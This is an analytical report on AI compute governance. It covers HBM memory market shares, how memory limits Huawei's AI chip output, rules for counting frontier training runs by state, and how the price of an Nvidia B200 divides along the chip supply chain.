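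The alternative is to count bits, the amount of data the memory can hold. UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of all HBM bits in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, which gives South Korea 80%. If Samsung sold more HBM4 than its rivals and its average price were 50% above theirs, it would earn 51% of revenue from its 41% of bits. Bits are better for estimating how many AI chips the memory could supply, because a chip needs a certain number of gigabytes regardless of their price.

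However, not every memory stack works in every chip. Chinese firms hold old HBM2E stacks of 16 gigabytes each, but the cheaper version of Huawei's 950DT has four places for memory and needs a faster 24-gigabyte stack in each. Three of the old stacks have the same capacity as two of the new ones, but this version of the 950DT cannot use them.

Counting by generation also changes which firm leads. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) gives the speed of Samsung's HBM4 as 11.7 gigabits a second per connection, 22% above the fastest HBM3E. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026, whereas SK Hynix's volume production was delayed until the third quarter. A count of HBM4 alone would therefore probably have put Samsung ahead of SK Hynix in the first half of the year, when most HBM revenue still came from HBM3E. Which firm leads matters more to Nvidia than to a coalition, because both are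 South Korean.

### China's memory and its missing HBM

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. The 10% figure is uncertain, since an earlier Counterpoint release gave 7% and TrendForce gave 9.5%. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports 9% for the third quarter. CXMT does not appear in the HBM table.

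The two tables can differ this much because HBM is a small part of DRAM, so a firm can hold 10% of the DRAM market without making any HBM. Bernstein's estimates for Samsung and SK Hynix come to $16.3 billion for the third quarter. Including Micron would bring the total to about $20 billion if it kept its 18% share. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) relays TrendForce's figure of $193 billion for all DRAM, so HBM was roughly a tenth.

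CXMT reportedly began risk production of HBM3E, an early run before the process is fully qualified, around the beginning of September. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, mass production is possible in 2027. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports yields of only 20% to 30%.

CNews (2026), a Russian technology site that relays the same Reuters report, puts SK Hynix's yield at about 70%. If both firms stack twelve layers and most of their losses occur in stacking, CXMT gets each layer right roughly 90% of the time and SK Hynix 97%. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performs closer to SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. Chinese chip designers will probably buy it anyway because they are short of memory.

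Tom's Hardware reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project, and Huawei designs its own HBM but has not said who makes it. Once CXMT sells HBM, its share of revenue may exceed its share of bits sold, because Chinese designers already pay more for HBM than their foreign competitors.

### How memory limits Huawei

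Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

Epoch AI based the Huawei estimate on the memory available for each chip. Either version of the Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, which gives the approximate split in the last column.

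| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM make up only a seventh of Huawei's computing power, equal to about 0.5% of Nvidia's. Without them, Huawei's total would fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 3.3%. Their share may be even smaller if CXMT's production starts as late and as poorly as the autumn reports suggest.

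For the following years, Epoch AI models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then allows for yields and assumes five months from wafer to finished chip. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, because other Chinese chip designers also want some. XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, adds an amount equal to a tenth of CXMT's output.

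The result is about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei's share does not shrink from 4% to 1% on a like-for-like basis, since the first figure includes foreign memory and non-HBM chips and the second excludes them. With Chinese HBM alone, the share doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Two ratios account for the gap:

Nvidia's computing power ÷ Huawei's = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

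| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | Nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | About 9 times | About 100 times |

Memory accounts for nearly all of the gap in 2026. By 2028 China has far more HBM, but Nvidia's newer chips have so much more processing power per gigabyte that Huawei gains less than the memory figures would suggest. Huawei could also increase its processing power per gigabyte, but it would need more of SMIC's scarce advanced wafers.

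The 2028 figure depends on how much memory the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip that year, will have, which Nvidia has yet to settle. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, while reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. At a terabyte, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Huawei's share could rise to about 4%. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

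### Stockpiles, smuggling and a working Chinese line

As with chipmaking machines, shares of sales don't count what buyers already hold. In late 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US ban took effect in January 2025. A 910C needs eight of these stacks, and Epoch AI assumes one package in five fails, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.3 million chips. It should run out in 2026, so the ban will have taken about two years to have its full effect. A second stockpile of that size would roughly double the 1% forecast for 2028 if all of it went to Huawei.

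Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to raise Huawei's output much relative to Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls its estimate of current smuggling highly speculative because it infers the volume from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

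Huawei can also make chips without HBM. One of these, the 950PR, adds three times as much computing power in 2026 as the chips with Chinese HBM, and the 1% forecast leaves out chips without HBM. Huawei's plans through 2029 include no others, but a coalition that withheld HBM would give it a reason to change those plans. Chips without HBM would suit prefill better than generating long answers.

A successful Chinese HBM industry would change a coalition's coverage of frontier AI most, though slowly. CXMT has three DRAM fabs that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and Morgan Stanley thinks its capacity could reach 500,000 by 2028, about 15% of the world total. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case for 2030 in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei could make 12 to 18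 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but it is close to the computing power of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025.

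## Counts of frontier training runs

A count of training runs shows who has already built frontier AI, while chips, factories and memory indicate who could. The United States comes first in every count, and its share ranges from about half of the notable models released in 2025 to all of the very largest runs with published estimates. Whether China, France or Saudi Arabia appears depends on which runs are counted. Counting is also getting harder because the leading American developers now publish too little for outsiders to estimate the size of their newest runs.

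### Four counting rules

The simplest rule for counting frontier runs is a fixed threshold, which includes every run above a set number of FLOP, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A relative window includes every run within a set factor of the largest one, for example at least a tenth of its size. A top-N list includes the N largest runs. One can also add up the FLOP of each state's runs, so that larger runs count for more.

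Eight real models from 2024 to 2026, used only as an illustration, show how far the rules diverge. The estimates for Claude Opus 4, GLM-4-Plus, Mistral Large 2 and Metabrain come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and those for the other four come from the data behind Epoch AI's capability scores.

| Model | Developer | State | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | United States | 50 |
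| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | United States | 15 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | United States | 6.6 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | China | 3.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | France | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | China | 1.5 |
| Metabrain | Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | 0.97 |

| Rule | United States | China | France | Saudi Arabia | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 43% |
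| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Top five | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Sum (10²⁵ FLOP) | 71.6 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 89% |

A coalition of China, France and Saudi Arabia would cover more than half of the runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 11% of the computing and none of the runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The relative window depends heavily on the estimate for the largest run, Grok 4, which puts the minimum at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Grok 4 actually used only as much compute as Claude Opus 4, the minimum would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two Chinese models and one French model would enter the window.

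A top-N list avoids that problem, but someone has to choose N. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to its model database, defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI's page for the same database uses the top ten, which would include all eight models here.

### How analysts estimate training compute

Few developers publish the FLOP of a run, so analysts usually have to work it out. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One starts from the hardware:

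training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. The other method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

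Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count toward the number of operations.

Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, is one of the few large models whose training compute can be estimated both from chip-hours and from parameter and token counts. Meta reported using 1.72 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 9% more.

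For closed models, analysts often have neither set of inputs. In those cases, Epoch AI plots benchmark scores against training compute for models of known size and uses the plot to estimate the closed model's compute from its scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because part of their score comes from computing done after training.

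Sometimes training compute can only be estimated from cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI labels each estimate by how far off it might be, with 90% confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The GPT-5 estimate is Speculative, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a range that extends below the 10²⁵ line and above the 10²⁶ line. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimate is Likely and only 3% below 10²⁵, so the model is about as likely to count as not.

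### The latest national counts

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It reviewed top scorers on benchmarks, the most downloaded open models and recent releases from the best-equipped developers, and it searched Chinese leaderboards separately. By the developer's home state, 26 of the models are American (including Google DeepMind's), four Chinese, two French and one Saudi.

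Eight of the 26 American models have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips for runs of that size. Without these eight, the American share falls from 79% to 72%. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out, so the true total could be well above 33.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also uses Epoch AI's database, but counts all "notable" models released in a year. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a model as notable if it has over 5,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train (or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher), has over a million monthly users, set a record on a recognised benchmark or has similar historical significance. Epoch AI's staff can also add models at their discretion.

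| Count | Inclusion rule | United States | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, mid-2025 | All known models of at least 10²⁵ FLOP | 26 (79%) | 4 (12%) | France 2, Saudi Arabia 1 |
| Stanford HAI, data from February 2026 | Notable models released in 2025 | 50 (53%) | 30 (32%) | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each |

The percentages in the last row are shares of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. China does much better in this count because a model can be notable without a very large training run. South Korea appears only in this row, and one company, LG, accounts for four of its five models. Adding South Korea to a coalition would raise the coalition's coverage of notable models by about five percentage points but would not change its coverage in the count above 10²⁵ FLOP.

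A count of releases also gives more weight to companies that release often. OpenAI produced 19 of the 95 notable models, while Anthropic produced seven. This difference reflects how each company splits its work into products as well as how much it trains.

These counts are a poor measure of trends. The Next Web (2026) reports that China's count doubled from 15 to 30 in a year, while Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region. The 15 probably comes from the previous year's edition. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the total for 2024 has grown since then, and comparing figures from different editions counts late additions as new releases.

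The fourth rule sums training compute, so small releases add little to a state's total. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of Epoch AI's notable models by state and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. France and South Korea, which each have models in the other counts, account for very little.

### How a fixed line drifts

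When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its training run of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP was among the largest in the world. Two years later, developers in four states had trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a tenth of the size of the largest run in about 17 months.

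The EU's AI Act, which took effect in 2024, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". The threshold now covers many models far from the frontier. Inflection-2, for example, reached exactly 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would help for only a few years. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model in the database above that threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected a total of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many of them stay near the frontier.

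A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, would keep the count manageable. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models to meet that threshold in 2030, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56. But like any share, a relative threshold can hide growth in capacity outside the coalition. If all runs grow fivefold a year, an outsider whose largest run is always a twentieth the size of the coalition's never meets the threshold, yet within two years its largest run exceeds the coalition's original one. A fixed threshold gives better warning if the concern is whether outsiders can build a model with a particular dangerous ability.

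### Whose run is it?

Epoch AI's database assigns each model to the home state of the organisation that developed it. If a Beijing company trains a model on chips it rents in Malaysia, the database counts the run as Chinese. It has no field for where the chips are, so it can't be used to count runs by location.

Sources differ in how they credit models with developers in two states. One Epoch AI table lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro under both the United Kingdom and the United States, while another lists it under the United States alone. Stanford HAI credits a model to every state where at least one of its authors works, so a single model can count several times. Poleg splits a model's compute equally between the states.

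Google DeepMind developed six of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If all six count for both the United States and the United Kingdom, the United States has 26 models and the United Kingdom has six. Adding these totals counts those six twice, giving a British-American coalition 32 of the 33 models (97%) instead of 26 (79%). Splitting the six equally would give the right total, but would credit the United Kingdom with three runs that its government may have little power over.

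The number of training runs depends on whether fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller set of data, count as new runs. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database have a recorded base model that the same developer or another one trained earlier. Epoch AI includes a base model's training compute in the total for any model built on it.

Suppose a Canadian company downloads DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone may do, and fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵. Canada would have a model above the line even though the company did only 5% of the computing, while China's original would remain just below it. Adding up training compute by state would count DeepSeek's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP twice.

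Epoch AI's counts above a threshold avoid this by including only separate base runs. For example, it treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This rule works well as long as the further training is small, but if it grows to rival the original run, the counts will leave out some of the most important training that developers do.

### Missing estimates for the newest models

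Epoch AI's data for 2026 includes training compute estimates for two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but not for the American models GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding up the estimates for these five models would give China 100% of the compute. A chart that includes only models with a numerical estimate, as Poleg's does, could therefore show China gaining on the United States simply because Chinese developers disclose more.

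Even some older estimates have disappeared. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its later data include no figure for that model. Without Opus 4, only one of the eight models in the illustration is above 10²⁶ FLOP.

As of September 2026, the largest training run with a published estimate was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and Epoch AI put at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one would have exceeded 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or a developer may not have disclosed the size of such a run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The relative window's minimum depends on the size of the largest run, so it can't be set while that size is unknown. If the largest run was 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a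 tenfold window would exclude every model in the illustration except Grok 4.

Final training runs are also a small part of what developers do with their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve models to users, a larger share than in 2024. The rest went to research and training, and experiments used most of that portion in 2024. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used in December 2025 could have repeated a run of GPT-5's estimated size in little more than a day.

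Reinforcement learning makes the final run harder to measure. The model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that a grader scores highly. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter. The formula based on parameters and data omits this computation for discarded attempts, because they never become training data. To include it, an analyst would need to know how many attempts the developer generated, and companies rarely publish that number.

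### Capability scores as a substitute

If outsiders can't measure a training run, they can still test the resulting model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. It reflects improvements that don't show up in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

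Training compute can be a poor indicator of capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, even though Grok 4 was trained on a record amount of data.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 | 150.0 |
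| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.58 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 0.97 | 149.7 |

By these estimates, both Chinese models fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, yet they score higher than Grok 4. Their developers benefited from more recent methods, and the compute figures are uncertain, but error is unlikely to account for a fiftyfold gap in both cases. A coalition that counts only runs above the threshold would miss two models about as capable as the best American ones of the previous summer.

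Counting models by capability score also requires a rule for which ones to include. Epoch AI reports that every model to reach the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 was American, so a count of record holders gives the United States 100%. A fixed threshold of 150 ECI points would also include models that Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot released in the first half of 2026. If the rule instead includes models within a set distance of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3 points), an eight-point window excludes Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max (153.2 points), but a nine-point window includes it. The 90% intervals of the two scores overlap, so the data can't support such a fine distinction.

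Capability scores cannot be added up by state as FLOP can. Because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, two models that score 75 are not equivalent to one that scores 150, and percentages of scores are misleading. A coalition can therefore have a share of the models above some score, but not a share of the world's capability.

Developers also can't get a score until a model exists, and outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps to itself. Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician, for example, has an entry in Epoch AI's data but no ECI score. In contrast, a developer knows roughly how many FLOP a run will take before it starts, so a government can require it to report the run in advance. Even a secret run needs chips and electricity that somebody might notice.

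An average over many benchmarks can also hide a particular strength. A model with a middling score may be very good at finding software vulnerabilities, which could matter more to a coalition than the model's overall ability. Separate tests for each dangerous ability would help, provided the developer gives evaluators access.

Finally, a high score doesn't show who can use the model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A count by developer assigns each open-weight model to one state, but any state with enough chips can run it.

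## Value captured at each stage of the chip chain

Nvidia keeps about 82% of the price of a B200, one of its main AI chips. South Korean memory makers get about 7%, TSMC about 6%, and ASML probably no more than 1%. These shares show which states gain from the chip chain and would lose most if a coalition restricted it, but they don't reliably show which states could stop it.

### Sales, exports and value added

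Value added is a firm's sales minus the inputs it bought from other firms. *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), from the US government statistics centre NCSES, counts energy, materials and purchased services as inputs. Value added therefore pays for staff, taxes, profits and the wear on machines. Buying a machine counts as an investment rather than an input, so TSMC's value added includes money it then spends on machines from ASML.

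Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) follows an imaginary chip through three transactions. A contractor in Taiwan that buys no inputs charges Nvidia $10,000 to make the chip, Nvidia sells it to a server maker in Mexico for $40,000, and the server maker sells it to an American data centre for $50,000. The example also assumes that customs officers value the chip at its latest sale price.

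| Firm | Sales | Exports in customs records | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, Taiwan | $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Nvidia, United States | $40,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Server maker, Mexico | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |

The United States has 40% of the sales, none of the exports and 60% of the value added. Sales add up to twice what the data centre paid because the contractor's work is counted three times and Nvidia's twice. Nvidia has no exports because the chip first crosses the US border when it arrives inside a server. A ranking by exports can therefore differ greatly from one by value added. EconPol's *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* lists Taiwan, China and South Korea as the leading chip exporters.

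National accounts should correct for this, but only Taiwan's do. Taiwanese statisticians follow ownership and record just the $10,000 that Nvidia paid the contractor. American statisticians subtract the $50,000 server from GDP as an import and add no export for Nvidia's design work, so the $30,000 appears in no state's GDP. Shares calculated from GDP figures would give Taiwan and Mexico half of the chip's value each and the United States none.

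Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026, but most of its contribution is missing from US GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, confirmed Epoch AI's explanation of why. Statistics based on incomes do include Nvidia's contribution, since they count its wages, profits and taxes. International guidelines call for the US to record the sales behind this contribution as exports, but a change could take years. Until then, company accounts are a better starting point than GDP for estimating who captures the value of AI chips.

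### Where the price of a B200 goes

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the cost of each part of the chip. The technology news site gentic.news gives a range of $5,700 to $7,300 for the total production cost and a reported sale price of $30,000 to $40,000.

The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each. A wafer costs roughly $17,000 and has room for about 65 dies of that size. If 60% of them work, a good die costs about $435, or $870 for the pair. The 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, at $15 per gigabyte, cost another $2,880.

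Packaging has no published price, so Epoch AI estimates how much of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and divides that by the number of chips. When a finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside are lost too. At a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of Epoch AI's range, those losses add about $950 to the cost of each good chip. The rest of the cost is for power components, a circuit board and final assembly.

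At a price of $35,000, the money divides as follows:

| Part | Amount | Share of price | Home state of the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 8% | Mostly South Korea, some United States |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% | Taiwan |
| Logic dies | About $900 | 3% | Taiwan |
| Failed packages and other components | About $1,500 | 4% | Several |
| Nvidia's margin | $28,600 | 82% | United States |

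If the three memory makers supply the B200 in proportion to their shares of the whole market, about four-fifths of the memory revenue goes to South Korea and the rest to Micron, a US company. The United States then captures about 83% of the B200's price, nearly all of it through Nvidia. Moving production of the logic dies from Taiwan to Arizona would shift less than 3% of the price.

Nvidia's share is less certain than its cost. It would be 79% if a chip sold for $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. Nvidia also sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, on which Epoch AI thinks it earns a lower margin. The margin is not all profit, or even all value added, because Nvidia uses it to pay for research and for software and services from other firms. Correcting for these purchases would lower Nvidia's share more than America's, since American companies also lead in chip design software.

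ASML gets little of the $35,000 because TSMC and the memory makers spread the cost of a lithography machine over many chips. ASML has about a fifth of world equipment sales, so if those companies spent half of what they received for the dies and memory on new equipment, which is a generous assumption, ASML would get $380, or 1% of the price. The gap between ASML and Nvidia is smaller in yearly totals because ASML also sells machines for making other kinds of chips. But ASML's 2025 sales were still less than a third of Nvidia's pre-tax income in the United States, and world sales of chipmaking equipment were only about an eighth higher than that income.

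### The industry's own figures by stage

The best-known figures on the whole semiconductor chain come from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip companies, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Their *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) gives regional shares for 2019. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) reports newer ones from a briefing that draws on SIA, BCG and the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

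| Stage | US share, 2019 | US share, newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and reusable circuit designs | 74% | 68% |
| Chip design | 67% (logic only) | 51% (all chips) |
| Chipmaking equipment | 41% | 47% |
| Wafer fabrication | 12% | 10% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Not given | 3% |

The newer chip design figure, 51%, includes memory and simpler chips, in which American firms are weaker, so the drop from 67% is not a trend. Evertiq describes the two manufacturing shares as shares of capacity, which analysts normally count by location, whereas they normally count design shares by company headquarters. Because the rows use different measures, they can't be averaged into one American share of the chain's value.

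Even a proper average would need a weight for each stage, and the weights for AI chips are unusual. Design accounts for more than four-fifths of the price of a B200. Makers of simple chips for cars or washing machines have much lower margins than Nvidia, so for those chips fabrication accounts for more of the value and the United States for less. Official statistics also combine AI chips with other products. NCSES charts value added by country for an industry that includes circuit boards and other electronic components as well as chips.

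SIA has an interest in how governments read these numbers, because a low American share of fabrication supports its case for subsidies and large savings from specialisation support its case for open trade. The 2021 report estimates that regional specialisation avoided $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion of the investment needed for self-sufficient regions and made chips 35% to 65% cheaper. Those savings depend on BCG's assumptions about a hypothetical world, so they are less trustworthy than the shares, which can be checked against company revenues. The 47% share for equipment, for instance, is only slightly above the range implied by the revenues of the three largest American toolmakers.

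Shares by headquarters may also become a less accurate measure of where the work takes place. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) reports that design companies are spreading their hiring across more countries and that equipment makers are opening research and training centres in new regions. This can shift wages from one state to another while the profit stays in the company's home state.

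### Suppliers of suppliers

Shares of value show who earns money from the chain, but not who depends on it. Economists measure dependence with input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each state buys from every other. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD working paper, uses tables that separate chips from the wider computer and electronics industry. Without that separation, a car maker's purchases of chips would be counted together with its purchases of screens.

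Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, use such tables to trace a country's reliance on its suppliers' suppliers as well as its direct suppliers. Suppose Avaria makes $100 of servers with $10 of parts from Cestria and $40 of circuit boards from Borda, whose factories spend a quarter of their revenue on Cestrian parts. Trade statistics show that Avaria relies on Cestria for $10 of inputs, but the boards contain another $10 of Cestrian parts, so the true figure is $20.

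The same calculation can continue through any number of steps. If A is the matrix of each industry's purchases per dollar of its output, then A² gives the purchases of its suppliers, A³ those of their suppliers, and so on:

total reliance = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The series has a finite sum because inputs cost less than the output they go into, so the terms shrink toward zero.

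Baldwin and colleagues find that American industry relies on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, much more than ordinary trade data show, though they still consider the exposure modest across the whole economy. Trade data could also understate a coalition's reliance on chips from outsiders, since many chips cross borders inside boards, phones and cars.

Value added is a better measure than total reliance of who profits, but a worse measure of who would run short of supplies. If Cestria ships Avaria $10 of parts that contain $6 of Avarian materials, Cestria has added only $4 of value. But Avaria would lose the full $10 of parts if the Cestrian factory closed.

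### Is China more exposed than the United States?

An October 2026 Epoch AI study by Daniel Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. Carey traces chips through input-output tables and models both a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling in which trade ties between rivals break. The gap is plausible because China assembles many of the world's electronics and needs foreign chips to do it.

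The result suggests that if a coalition including the United States withheld chips, it would hurt China more than a similar shortage would hurt America, but the ratio alone doesn't show how large either loss would be. If the American loss were 0.5% of output, the Chinese loss would be 2.7 times that, or 1.35%, which a government might accept for a strategic goal. If the American loss were 4%, the Chinese loss would be nearly 11%.

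Other comparisons give different ratios. Insurance Journal (2026) reports Bloomberg Economics' estimates for a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. In the first year, GDP would be 11% lower in China and 6.6% lower in the United States, a ratio of 1.7. Chips explain only part of these losses, because a war would also disrupt shipping and finance. America's allies would lose more than the United States, with GDP down 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan and 10.9% in the European Union.

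The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds the reverse for the materials that go into microelectronics, where China generally depends less on its suppliers than the United States does. American industry is especially exposed to exporters of processed materials in China, the United Kingdom, Germany and the rest of the EU. Both results can be right, because China may need more foreign chips while the United States needs more foreign materials for making chips.

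Input-output models have limits that matter more for AI chips than for most goods:

- The tables treat all chips as one product. A dollar of chips for washing machines counts the same as a dollar of B200s, so a state's exposure says little about its AI developers.
- The simplest models keep the recipe fixed. They allow no substitutes and no stockpiles, which exaggerates the harm from a long disruption. Other models assume some degree of substitution, but nobody has good data on how easily a developer could replace an Nvidia chip with a Huawei one.
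- The tables follow recorded trade, so they miss smuggled chips. They also record cloud services without showing which customers rent AI chips.
- They rest on national accounts, so they may inherit the gap where Nvidia's contribution should be.

A measure of inputs also leaves out the finished goods that consumers buy. If a stoppage in Taiwan closed a phone factory in Shenzhen, the lost production would count as Chinese, though American shoppers would go without phones too.

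### Who would pay for a restriction

The value each country captures matters because governments weigh costs before they join a coalition. For every unsold B200, the United States loses up to $28,600 through Nvidia, and Taiwan loses about $2,000 in revenue. The United States therefore has the most money at stake in a ban on AI chip sales, even if their losses would hurt smaller economies more.

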